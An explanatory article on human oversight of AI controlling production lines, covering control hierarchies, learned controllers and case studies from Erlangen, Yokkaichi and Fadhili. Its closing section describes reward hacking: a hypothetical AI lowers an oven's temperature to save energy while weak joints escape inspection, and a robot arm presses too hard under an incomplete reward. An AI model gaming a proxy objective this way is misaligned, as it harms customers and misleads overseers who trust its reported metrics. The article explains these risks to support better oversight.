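# Human oversight of AI that runs factories and production lines

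## What does it mean for an AI to control a production line?

A production line is a sequence of machines that turns material into a product. On almost any modern line, a control system made up of computers reads the sensors and moves the valves, motors and robots. Most of these computers follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some factories now give part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. Human oversight of such software is people's ability to see what it is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines oversight similarly, as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The paper is about decisions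 such as welfare claims and exam grades, but its main warning, that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes, applies to machinery too.

"An AI controls the line" can describe very different arrangements. A hypothetical line coats steel brackets with powder paint and hardens the paint in a gas oven at 180 °C. An AI there might adjust the gas valve, choose the oven temperature, pick which customer's brackets run first, or only warn that a burner is wearing out. People could supervise any of these, but not in the same way or at the same speed.

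### One loop: measure, compare, correct

The oven's thermometer reads 174 °C. The controller, a small industrial computer, compares this with the setpoint, the target value of 180 °C, and calculates an error of 6 degrees. It opens the gas valve a little, measures again, and repeats the cycle for as long as the oven runs. This is called feedback control. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2023 security guide for industrial equipment, calls it a closed loop, because the output (the temperature) feeds back into the input (the gas). In an open loop, the valve would stay at a fixed setting whatever the temperature, and in manual mode, a person would turn it.

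The commonest rule for the correction is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If *e* is the error, the valve position is

valve = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (sum of *e* over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

The first term responds to the current error. The second keeps growing while any error remains, so it removes a small, persistent gap, such as one a leaking door might cause. The third partly closes the valve when the temperature is rising fast, before it overshoots. Engineers tune the loop by choosing the three constants.

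This loop doesn't test whether 180 °C is the right temperature for the paint. That setpoint comes from outside the loop, and a controller that works perfectly will hold it just as steadily if it is wrong.

### The levels above the loop

| Level | A decision on the bracket line | Usual pace | Who or what usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | None: they measure the oven and move the valve | Continuous | Nobody |
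| Controller | How far to open the gas valve | Milliseconds to seconds | A fixed program |
| Optimiser | Which oven temperature and belt speed to aim for | Minutes to hours | An operator, an engineer or software |
| Scheduling software | Which order to run next, and in which colour | Minutes to days | A planner, with software |
| Business targets | How many brackets to make this quarter | Weeks to months | Managers |

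Industry has a standard for this layering, ISA-95, and OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary* gives time frames close to those above. It adds that each level has its own idea of "real time". For the systems that manage work on the shop floor, that means a few seconds after the event. For business software it can mean a few hours after the end of a shift, so a manager looking at current figures may be looking at brackets already on a lorry. (The levels also have numbers, but rival schemes number them differently, and names are safer.)

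Each level controls the one below mostly by giving it targets, called setpoints. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to the controllers and collects measurements from them, and one loop's output can serve as the next loop's setpoint. The layers must run at clearly different speeds or they interfere with one another. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) applies this requirement to all three of the designs it compares. If the oven needs ten minutes to settle and the optimiser picks a new temperature every minute, the optimiser is reacting to measurements taken before its earlier settings have had their full effect.

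The optimiser's objective is usually economic. In a chemical plant, the objective might be to minimise the cost of raw material and energy minus the value of the product. At a higher level, company planners set volumes weekly, monthly or quarterly, according to the process-control textbook chapter *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*. They often use linear programming, a standard method for dividing limited resources among competing uses.

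AI can enter at any of these levels, but its role differs between them. Close to the valves, it mostly assists the existing controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes many learning systems that adjust a PID controller's constants and leave the controller in place. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) found that researchers who tried learned controllers on physical equipment had mostly kept to such tuning or to problems with few variables. One level up, machine learning can replace the optimiser and supply the setpoints itself, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). Bloor and colleagues see the best case for learning where prices or demand change about as fast as the process itself, because each decision then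 affects what is possible later.

An AI that chooses setpoints often has no older program to replace. The control engineer Sigurd Skogestad notes in the lecture *Supervisory control* that industry rarely uses real-time optimisers and that manual control is still common. The AI may therefore be taking over from an operator, who could have told a colleague why the oven was at 185 °C that morning.

Many industrial AI systems do not give commands. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, mostly lists uses of AI that detect faults, predict maintenance needs or advise an operator. It places predictive models near the machines and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the business offices. That division is becoming less clear. *From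 Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a common driver through which language models can operate laboratory and manufacturing equipment.

### What a supervisor can inspect

Suppose software lowers an oven's temperature to 172 °C overnight and the supervisor wants to know why. The answer depends heavily on what kind of software it is.

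If a fixed program lowered the temperature, the supervisor can read the rule behind the change on a screen, though the rule may be a bad one. Factory controllers commonly run ladder logic, a notation that looks like an electrical wiring diagram, and the program would contain a rung that lowers the temperature when, say, the thin brackets are running.

A model-based optimiser works from predictions instead of such a rule. The best-known kind, model predictive control, uses equations for how the oven responds to gas and load. At each step it predicts the results of many possible sequences of moves, picks the cheapest one that stays within set limits, carries out its first move and starts again. The supervisor can compare the predicted temperature with the actual one and inspect the equations, prices and limits. One of these is usually the source of an odd decision. Building a good model is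 hard, though, and Skogestad (2023) argues in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that combinations of simple control loops can run complex processes with much less information.

A learned policy is harder to question. A policy is a mapping from the state of the plant to an action, and reinforcement learning is a way of finding one by trial and error. The software tries an action, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers often do much of this training in a simulator, since a real oven would ruin a great many brackets. Bloor and colleagues illustrate the idea with a process that has only a few possible temperatures and concentrations. Choosing "high coolant flow" at medium temperature moves the process to low temperature nine times in ten and leaves it where it was the tenth time. Every step carries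 a cost, for instance for energy or for distance from the target. Training looks for the policy π that makes the expected total cost smallest:

minimise over π: E[ φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + … ]

Here x is the state at each step, u is the action, φ is the cost of that step, and E is the average over random outcomes. Reward is cost with the sign reversed. The engineers write φ but not π, which is whatever policy was found to score well.

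The supervisor with the cool oven can read the scoring formula and the log of inputs and outputs, but the neural network that turns those inputs into outputs is a large table of numbers, none of which stands for "thin brackets". Explaining its decisions takes extra work. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) combined three analyses of a learned controller for industrial air compressors: one divided the credit for each decision among the inputs, another measured how sensitive the output was to small changes, and the third altered the inputs to see what happened. It found that the controller's policy was physically plausible and anticipated demand. That is encouraging for one system, but CISA and its partner agencies regard it as an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for industrial control. They also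 warn of drift, in which a model loses accuracy because production has moved away from the conditions in its training data.

Keeping an AI within limits is also difficult. A model-based optimiser can treat "never above 200 °C" as a hard boundary on its plans, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. Bloor and colleagues point out that the usual mathematical framework for learning under constraints satisfies them only on average, which is typically not enough for engineering. For example, an oven can meet its temperature limit on average and still exceed it every afternoon.

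A control system can use machine learning and still be readable to its operators. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, kept the ordinary written recipe for a chemical reactor and used learning to adjust only its parameters and those of its simple controllers. In simulation, this performed nearly as well as an optimal controller, and an operator could still read it as a recipe. How much a supervisor can inspect depends more on how much of the system engineers leave to learning than on whether it learns at all.

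### The control system and the safety system

Everything so far belongs to the control system, which is there to make good brackets cheaply. A plant that can hurt people often also has a safety system, a separate set of equipment with a much narrower job. On the invented oven, it might consist of its own thermometer, a simple logic unit and its own gas valve, which shuts when the temperature passes 230 °C. NIST describes the general form, common in chemical plants and refineries, as sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state when a predetermined threshold is crossed. In a safe state, the process can rest without harming anyone.

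A safety system is valuable because it is independent of the control system. Engineers often build it so that a control system failure cannot disable it, and they traditionally kept the two systems physically separate and unconnected. Some newer designs let the two exchange information or put both in one device. Engineers also rate safety systems by how reliably they work when needed, which is hard to demonstrate for a learned policy. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

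A safety system doesn't monitor product quality. If an optimiser holds the oven at 165 °C all night to save gas and the paint never hardens properly, the safety system won't shut any valves, because no safety threshold has been crossed. Only the people and checks around the control system can catch the problem.

### Where the person stands

People can supervise an automated decision from three positions. A person "in the loop" approves each action before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the system act and steps in when something looks wrong. When people are "out of the loop", nobody watches in real time, and they learn what happened from records, alarms or the product. Some authors reserve "out of the loop" for systems in which a person could not intervene. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), adds "human in command", where people set the rules and limits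 within which the AI operates. This can be combined with any of the three positions.

Nobody can approve a valve movement every second, so speed rules out some positions for the human overseer. NIST accepts that automatic controllers may be necessary where people cannot keep up. In the same list of design considerations, NIST also says human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations. Both can be true in one factory because they can apply at different levels. On the bracket line, the valve loop runs unwatched. An operator watches the optimiser's temperature changes on a screen and can overrule them, and a planner approves the AI's proposed schedule each morning.

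When the operator accepts a change from 180 to 172 °C, that one click also accepts every valve movement that follows. If the change was a bad one, an operator who watches only the loops won't notice, because the oven is holding 172 °C as instructed. Zhu and Cai make the general point that people in different oversight positions see different information, so someone approving a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in its execution, while someone shown every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

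The middle position, keeping people on the loop, has the most critics. Chris Draper, who runs the AI company morriganAI, said in an interview for *AI Systems May Be Creating Hidden Risk on the Factory Floor* (Moore, 2026) that most systems now going into factories work this way. He argues that none should do so in production, because the person watching grows comfortable and stops catching errors. Draper offers no measurements, and a ban seems too strong for slow decisions that leave time to check. CISA and its partners more moderately advise limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop. They warn that when an AI acts directly, problems can grow before operators know about them. If the AI only makes recommendations, the plant can review them through its ordinary procedure for approving changes.

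Whether people are on the factory floor does not determine their role in overseeing the AI. A lights-out factory runs for set periods with nobody on the floor, but staff can still follow production remotely and receive alerts, according to *Lights-out factory*, a page by Siemens, which sells software for such factories. A crowded floor may also have nobody watching the optimiser.

### Why a factory is not like software

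Engineers can often fix a bad software update by restoring the previous version, but restoring a production line's previous setpoint does not repair the parts it has already made. If steel brackets went through an oven at the wrong setting, the factory must rework them, scrap them or ship them with the defect.

Processes also have inertia. After the gas valve shuts, the oven walls stay hot for a long time, and if someone also stops the belt, the brackets inside keep baking. Many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST notes that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead and usually cannot just restart a component the way an office would. Correcting an AI's decision therefore has its own delays and side effects.

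A setting also applies to every unit until somebody changes it, so a mistake affects roughly as many units as the line makes before someone notices. If the hypothetical line makes 40 brackets a minute and the paint-adhesion test comes back after 20 hours, a wrong temperature will already have affected 48,000 brackets.

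## Which production does AI already run, and what do people still decide?

Publicity about "AI-run" factories mixes up three arrangements. Many plants with nobody on the floor follow programs that engineers wrote, and AI has little to do with the cutting or assembly. Elsewhere, AI drafts a production plan and a person decides whether to use it. In at least two plants, one making chemicals and one treating natural gas, software trained by reinforcement learning moves the valves itself, though both plants still have operators.

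### Factories with nobody on the floor

Lights-out production is older than today's AI. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) dates the ambition to the 1980s, when computer-controlled machine tools seemed to make uninterrupted output possible. High costs and poor sensors held it back for decades. The usual example of success is FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. FANUC says its robots have built other robots unattended for up to 30 days at a time since 2001. The robots repeat movements that engineers programmed.

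According to Singh, the convincing results are mostly in high-volume work with little variety. A group of machines that makes the same part for weeks can run overnight unattended. Pallet changers bring fresh metal, a robot loads it, gauges measure the part during machining, and software tracks wear on the cutting tools. Engineers make nearly all the decisions beforehand, including what counts as a bad part. The system easily fails when something varies in a way they did not plan for, such as a change in the mix of products or a single clamp drifting out of position. It is also expensive, and although firms with steady demand recover the cost, workshops with short runs rarely do.

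China has built many such plants. For *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to the 'dark factories'"), published by the state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) visited a machine-tool maker in Shenyang at ten at night. Driverless carts were taking workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms clamped them in place. A section head said that one worker used to tend at most two machines, loading them by hand, and that the automated line had raised production efficiency by 50%. The company has converted three workshops this way.

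AI does less here than the headline implies, and nothing in Wu and Hong's report suggests that it decides how to cut the metal. The algorithms they describe in Shenyang spot open flames and people smoking, and raise an alarm. The company says these algorithms made safety management over 30% more efficient, though it is unclear what that measures. A separate system for managing energy and lighting cut monthly energy use by about 15%.

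The same report covers an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Two large mills grind the ore while robots inspect and clean, and the equipment follows instructions from raw material to finished product. Staff control the whole process from a room 2 km away. Wu and Hong mention AI, big data and cloud computing at the plant but don't attribute any particular decision to AI. People still run the plant much as they would an ordinary one, but they are too far away to hear a bearing grinding or smell something burning.

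Xiaomi's phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing is harder to classify. When the company presented it in 2024, its chief executive, Lei Jun, said that it ran around the clock, could make ten million phones a year, and had software that could diagnose faults and improve the process on its own. AI may therefore make some of the decisions there. But much of that description would also fit a fixed fault-finding program, and an outsider can't tell from a launch presentation which of the two the factory uses.

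National figures don't show how much production AI runs either. Wu and Hong give China's totals as more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories, 9,000 "advanced" ones, 500 "excellent" ones and 15 at the leading level. A smart factory can still employ many people. Over 30% of China's larger manufacturers now use AI in some form, but this would include a camera that detects cigarettes as well as a controller that runs a furnace.

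Nieves (2026) argues in *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth* that highly automated plants are "not self-directing", because people program and calibrate them and adapt them when conditions change. Nieves runs a robotics company, Plus One Robotics, and has a commercial interest in how manufacturers see this, but the description fits the plants above. It may not fit all plants for long, since Nieves also notes that analysts expect at least one car assembly plant, in China or the United States, to run without people directly involved by 2030.

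Tesla ran into the limits of automation in 2018, when it had filled its Model 3 lines with robots and was missing its production targets. Chief executive Elon Musk told CBS News that April that the company had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts because it did not work. He also wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". On an earnings call in May, he described a robot that was bad at picking up the fluffy mats it was supposed to place on battery packs, a job that human hands do easily. These were conventional robots, so the episode is evidence about soft materials and unplanned variation, not about AI. The failure was also easy to notice because Tesla counted its cars every week and was making too few.

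The names given to factory software can be misleading, so it helps to check whether the software can change anything. Many factories say they have a digital twin, a computer model kept in step with the real plant. Singh reports that many of these are "digital shadows", dashboards that receive sensor data but can't send anything back to the equipment, so a person has to read them. Interviews with maintenance staff suggest that most projects are still pilots or narrow applications such as detecting unusual readings.

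### Erlangen: AI drafts the plan and a planner chooses

In October 2026 the German engineering company Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia presented new AI tools at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The plant employs about 1,000 people and makes power electronics and automation equipment. One of the tools helps decide which orders run on which lines and when. Planners used to weigh capacity, materials and delivery dates mostly from experience.

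Siemens describes the new procedure as follows. When an order arrives, an AI agent generates several ways of fitting it in and shows the planners how each would affect a set of performance indicators. A digital twin of the whole factory then tests the proposals before anything changes on the floor, and finally a person decides. *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*, a report by the German news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, describes that last step as a dialogue in which a person settles with the AI agents how to carry out the plan.

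Suppose a customer wants 600 motor drives in ten days. The agent proposes working overtime on Saturday, delaying another customer's order, or moving production to a second line. The simulation shows that the second line would run out of connectors on Thursday, so the planner has to judge between the other two options. Overtime costs more, but the planner chooses it, knowing that the other customer has already had two late deliveries this year and may leave.

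The planner was useful in that example because the indicators did not include late deliveries to one particular customer. Somebody chose those indicators earlier, and they are the closest thing the system has to an objective. A planner who sees three scored options can reject all of them, but will find it much harder to notice a fourth that the agent never generated. The digital twin doesn't help, since it tests whether a plan would work, not whether it is desirable. How much the planner decides depends on having the time and permission to question the list.

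Siemens says that planning with agents at its Erlangen factory "can enable" cost savings of "up to" 20%. That figure is a maximum, and Siemens does not say which costs it covers or how much is saved in an average week. The larger figures in the same announcement, up to 85% less engineering effort and up to 40% less time to market, are for preparing the inspection of new circuit boards, not for planning. Levi (2026), in *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision stays with a person"), a report for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, points out that the 40% applies only to getting new products ready, not to the speed of the whole factory.

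The inspection tool uses cameras to check circuit boards for faults, and it has to learn from examples of good and bad boards. Engineers used to wait for physical prototypes to provide these. Now AI generates thousands of realistic pictures from the board's digital design, some of them with defects, and engineers train the inspection system on those. Siemens says the old preparation took several weeks, while dpa reports that teaching the system by hand took several hours each time and that production had to stop for it. Both may be true if one refers to a completely new board and the other to a new version of an existing one, but saving 85% of several weeks is very different from saving 85% of several hours.

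Machine Design's *Factory Tour* reports a broader claim from Siemens that AI, digital twins and robotics together raised productivity at Erlangen by 69% and cut energy use by 42%. The magazine adds that the figures reflect internal testing and that its visit was part of a press event sponsored by Siemens. Because the claim combines AI with digital twins and robotics, it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

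In a joint press release in January 2026, Siemens and Nvidia announced the first "fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", beginning with Erlangen. An "AI Brain" would keep analysing the digital twin, test improvements virtually and turn the results into changes on the factory floor. The technology they showed ten months later keeps a person between the test and the change, at least in planning. But Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world* still lists digital twins that optimise in real time "without human intervention" among the partners' aims. Cedrik Neike, a member of Siemens' managing board, told dpa that factories could so far automate 30 or 40% of their processes and that AI would make 70 or 80% possible.

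The planner's approval also covers only one part of the factory. Siemens says it uses more than 100 AI algorithms at Erlangen, across production, logistics, inspection and maintenance, but it does not list which of them act without human approval. A vision system that checks every circuit board on a busy line would be a likely example.

### Yokkaichi: AI moves the valves

The best-documented case of AI in direct control is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by heating a mixture to separate substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the AI. Almost everything known about the project comes from these companies.

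The difficulty was keeping the liquid in the column at a steady level, because fluctuations reduce the quality of the butadiene. The column is heated by waste heat and by steam, which costs money, so the aim was to use as much of the waste heat as possible. Two valves largely determined the result. Rain or snow could suddenly cool the air and upset the balance, and operators had to find new valve positions that kept the level steady and the product pure without wasting steam.

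Staff had tried to automate the valves and failed. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID controllers handle several simultaneous disturbances or constantly changing targets poorly. The plant had also tried advanced process control, in which a predictive model adjusts the PID controllers' setpoints. Yokogawa says this method has trouble with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the material. The operators therefore set both valves by hand, day and night, and intervened often when the weather changed.

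Yokogawa wanted to try Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) on a real plant. The company developed this reinforcement learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Its main attraction is that it learns from relatively few trials. Yokogawa had tested it in 2019 on a training rig of three connected water tanks, and then on a simulation of an entire chemical plant. The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry.

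The companies first built a simulator of the column from its design information and trained the AI in it. The AI's reward had to reflect several aims, including a steady level and low use of steam. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, has called reward design the key to reinforcement learning. JSR provided knowledge of the plant, set the problems for the AI to solve and judged whether the system was safe.

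Engineers then compared the trained controller with records of past operation, checking whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. After that they ran it on live data. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer case study with interviews, reports that during this phase the AI suggested valve settings and the operators typed them into the control system themselves. An experienced person therefore saw each number before it affected the column, and the companies checked whether the veterans were satisfied with the AI's suggestions. This test is easy to run and catches a controller that is obviously wrong, but it can't fully show how the controller behaves alone, because the operator can still reject a bad suggestion.

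The companies let the AI set the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and staff had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa reports that the butadiene met its specifications and was good enough to ship, and that people "basically" only had to monitor.

In the interviews, one of the plant's managers or engineers recalled getting several calls from operators during the 35 days, "asking if it was OK to stop the AI". The operators were nervous because the AI was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The plant's staff explained that a person struggles to adjust two valves at once, while the AI does it routinely. They later came to see some of its moves as know-how they could learn from.

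The calls are probably the project's most useful evidence about oversight. The operators did their job by noticing that the column was being run strangely. But from the control room, it is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar move is clever or wrong, at least until the level responds. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, yet whatever explanations the operators had did not resolve their doubts. They phoned before acting. None of the people interviewed said whether the operators needed permission to stop the AI, or what answer they got.

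Staff said they had "no worries at all" about AI controlling a real plant. They had safety equipment, and they could stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. For these two valves, though, normal operation had meant a person choosing the positions by hand, so the fallback works only as long as operators remember how to do that.

The AI resumed operation in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of the following year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it held the level steady without problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer. ENEOS Materials officially adopted it in March 2023. Based on a market-research firm's survey of public sources, Yokogawa called this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

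Yokogawa's accounts of that year disagree on whether the AI control model changed after a shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after staff modified the plant during a shutdown, and treats this as evidence of robustness. The later case study says that Yokogawa modified the model using data from the first run, and that this new, more stable version started after the shutdown in April 2022. There may have been a second shutdown, or "the same model" may have meant the same basic design. The difference matters to potential buyers because a controller that keeps working after the plant changes needs much less supervision than one that engineers have to revise.

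The result that companies and journalists quote most is a 40% cut in steam. The 2023 announcement compares this with the steam the plant had used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. That may not be all the steam the column uses, let alone the whole plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level. A 40% cut would then save 1.6 tonnes an hour, or 16% of the column's steam. The later case study reports a 40% reduction in "steam usage" without the qualification.

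Manual control is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. Operators who look after a whole section of a plant may well use extra steam to be safe, and any automatic system that kept the level steady would let them use less. The companies say they tried conventional automation and couldn't make it work, which is some evidence that AI was needed. But they have not published a comparison with a newly designed conventional controller, so it is uncertain how much of the saving required AI.

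A learned controller has run part of a real chemical plant for years, and by the companies' account it has made acceptable product with less steam and less work for the operators. The case study gives a working range of 5% either side of the target level, which staff want to reduce to about 2%. Staff also say the AI's reliability is "100%", but even a good record can't support that claim, particularly as they mention in the same answer that they can return to the current model if its successor fails.

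### Fadhili, and AI control as a standard feature

In 2025 Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant uses a liquid called an amine to remove acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from raw natural gas. The amine absorbs these gases, then releases them when heated by steam so that the plant can reuse it. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that several coordinated FKDPP agents now control this process directly. Each agent is a trained controller like the one at Yokkaichi and does not plan in words as a chatbot might.

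Much as before, the companies trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's Yokogawa control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. They introduced the agents in three phases, optimising different sections until AI controlled the core of the process. A phased introduction makes sense with several controllers because each can disturb the conditions another was trained for, and staff can trace a problem more easily if they have changed only one section.

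In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. The process was also more stable and needed far fewer manual interventions. The companies released these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way, but Yokogawa's chief executive already said the results had "exceeded expectations". The announcement doesn't give the purity of the treated gas, which matters because a plant can use less amine and steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly. Aramco presumably monitors purity closely, but without that figure readers can't tell whether the agents made the process more efficient or only ran it closer to its purity limit.

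Manual interventions may have fallen because the agents now handle disturbances that used to need a person, as the companies intend. They may also have fallen because operators have become more reluctant to interfere with moves they don't understand. The Yokkaichi calls suggest that this reluctance is real, at least early on, and a count of interventions can't distinguish between the two causes.

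Direct AI control is becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that the company would build AI functions into CENTUM, its main control system, as standard from 19 November 2026. The new version supports "AI control" and adds "AI estimation". At Yokkaichi, the AI's inventors and the people who ran the column worked together for a year and a half. Later customers may get the same kind of controller with much less support. They will decide whether to have operators type in its suggestions before it controls the plant directly.

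### Who decides, and who supplies the evidence

Companies that sell these systems supply nearly all of this evidence. Yokogawa began selling its AI control service a month before it announced the adoption at Yokkaichi. Siemens uses Erlangen to test products that it then sells, and receives about 3,000 customer visits there a year. Xinhua belongs to a government that is promoting AI in manufacturing. The reports may still be true, and some details, such as the operators' phone calls, are more believable because a marketing department had no obvious reason to include them. Selection is a larger problem, because a plant that tries an AI controller for a month and switches it off is unlikely to issue a press release. Published cases can therefore show that direct control is possible, but not how often it works.

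It would help a great deal if Yokogawa and its customers published ordinary records of how often and why operators switched the AI off, and of how much product failed its specifications before and after the AI took over. They could also alternate weeks of AI and manual control to separate the AI's effect from that of the weather or other improvements to the plant.

The table shows who makes which decisions in each case. Wu and Hong do not discuss objectives at the two Chinese plants, so those entries are inferred from how programmed production generally works.

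| Case | Who sets the objective | Who approves actions | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenyang machine-tool workshops | Managers and engineers, through orders and programs | Nobody approves individual moves | Xinhua does not say |
| Ansteel ore plant | Managers and engineers | Staff control the process from 2 km away | The same staff, from the remote control room |
| Erlangen production planning | Siemens, through the performance indicators it chooses | A planner decides on each plan | The planner can reject a plan; Siemens does not say who can halt the other AI systems |
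| Yokkaichi butadiene column | JSR, later ENEOS Materials, set the task; Yokogawa built the AI | Operators entered each setting during the trial phase; nobody approves them now | Plant staff can return to the ordinary control system; in 2022 operators phoned to ask first |
| Fadhili gas treatment | Aramco and Yokogawa; the announcement does not say how they divided the work | Nobody approves individual moves | The plant's safety functions still apply; the announcement does not say who may switch off the agents |

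## How does a wrong objective turn into wrong products?

Someone has to tell an AI controller what to aim for, but sensors can rarely measure what a company actually wants. A company that glues metal housings together wants joints that hold for ten years. Its software needs a number within minutes, so engineers choose one available in that time, such as the energy used per housing, on condition that every housing passes inspection. This number is a proxy for the company's real goal, and it works as long as the two improve and worsen together.

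*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers. It notes that training often has to rely on proxies, because the true goal occurs too rarely to learn from or is too hard to specify. It defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The software need not malfunction for this to happen. Often it optimises exactly the objective its designers wrote, which differs slightly from what they meant.

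### A line that saves eight cents a unit

A hypothetical production line cures the glue in its housings at 180 °C. Nobody can measure the strength of a joint without breaking it, so the engineers tell the AI to minimise energy cost per unit while making sure every unit passes a camera inspection at the end of the line.

The AI tries small changes and finds that 172 °C saves €0.08 a unit. The camera passes everything as before, because weak glue looks the same as strong glue. But 3% of the joints made at 172 °C fail later, in customers' hands, and each failure costs the company €40. For an average unit:

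measured gain = €0.08

true change = €0.08 − 0.03 × €40 = −€1.12

A careless operator might set an oven too hot or too cold, but the AI errs in one direction. It keeps lowering the temperature as long as that saves money and nothing in its objective gets worse, so it tends to give up whatever costs money and isn't measured.

The line then makes 1,200 units an hour at the new temperature, and about 3% of them have a weak joint. Every 8 hours a laboratory tests the strength of five units by pulling them apart, and it reports the results 4 hours later. The probability that a sample includes at least one weak joint is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, so it takes an average of 1/0.14, or roughly seven, samples to find the fault. If the temperature changed just after a sample, this takes about 61 hours on average, including the laboratory's delay. By then the line has made nearly 72,800 units, of which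 about 2,180 are bad. The bad units will cost about €87,000, compared with €5,800 saved on energy.

Some delays would be much longer than the 61-hour average. In about one case in ten, the laboratory would find nothing in fifteen samples, which is five days' worth. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that staff would stop the line and suspect the oven after finding one weak joint.

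The table shows what different changes to the checks would achieve.

| Change | Average time to detection | Units made by then | Bad units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 hours | 72,800 | 2,180 |
| Laboratory reports at once | 57 hours | 68,000 | 2,040 |
| 10 units every 8 hours | 34 hours | 41,400 | 1,240 |
| 20 units every 8 hours | 22 hours | 25,800 | 780 |
| 5 units every 2 hours | 18 hours | 21,800 | 650 |
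| AI may not go below 178 °C | Not needed | – | None, if joints made at 178 °C are sound |

A faster laboratory barely helps, because its delay accounts for only 4 of the 61 hours. Larger samples help a lot, and spreading the same 20 tests over the shift helps slightly more.

The temperature limit helps most, but whoever sets it has to know roughly the temperature at which the glue starts to weaken. If nobody does, the factory can find out by testing a setting before adopting it. The laboratory would have to break 99 units made at 172 °C to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 3% of units. The line makes that many in five minutes, and about three of them would be bad.

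It would be hard to fix the AI's objective by adding joint failures at €40 each, because the AI would have almost no data on them. The laboratory breaks fifteen units a day, and at 172 °C it would find no failures on 63% of days.

In this example, the objective left out the strength of the joint. The same bad joints could have come from an inspection that gave high scores to the wrong thing, a simulator that modeled curing incorrectly, or a new batch of glue that the AI had not encountered in training. Each cause needs a different repair, and researchers have documented each one on robots or industrial equipment.

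### Something missing from the objective

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's open palm, a job in which the arm can't avoid touching the hand. When the training reward counted only reaching the object, the arm pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons in 52% of runs. The study's limit for discomfort was 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. Adding a term for force to the reward cut the figure to 13%, and the arm took no longer to do the job. A gentler motion was therefore possible from the start, but the first reward didn't favor it.

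The new term lowered the reward for hard contact but did not rule it out, so 13% of runs still broke the limit. The formula gives 500 points for touching the object, plus 50 minus the force in newtons. A gentle touch of 10 newtons earns 540 points, and a blow of 100 newtons earns 450, which is still high. Doubling the term's weight made the arm too cautious. Violations fell to 0.2% only when the reward also covered smooth movement and a slower approach near the hand.

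In 360 handovers between a real robot arm and 12 people, the force stayed below 10 newtons. But a separate layer capped the arm's speed in those trials, so the result doesn't show how the arm would have behaved with the reward alone.

A plant's objective also needs weights like these, many of them for goals with no natural price. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, name reliable heat supply and limiting machine wear as goals that operators can't directly express in money. For the learned controller they describe, the plant's existing rule-based controller served as a reference for realistic weights. This is sensible, but it carries over whatever priorities the old controller had.

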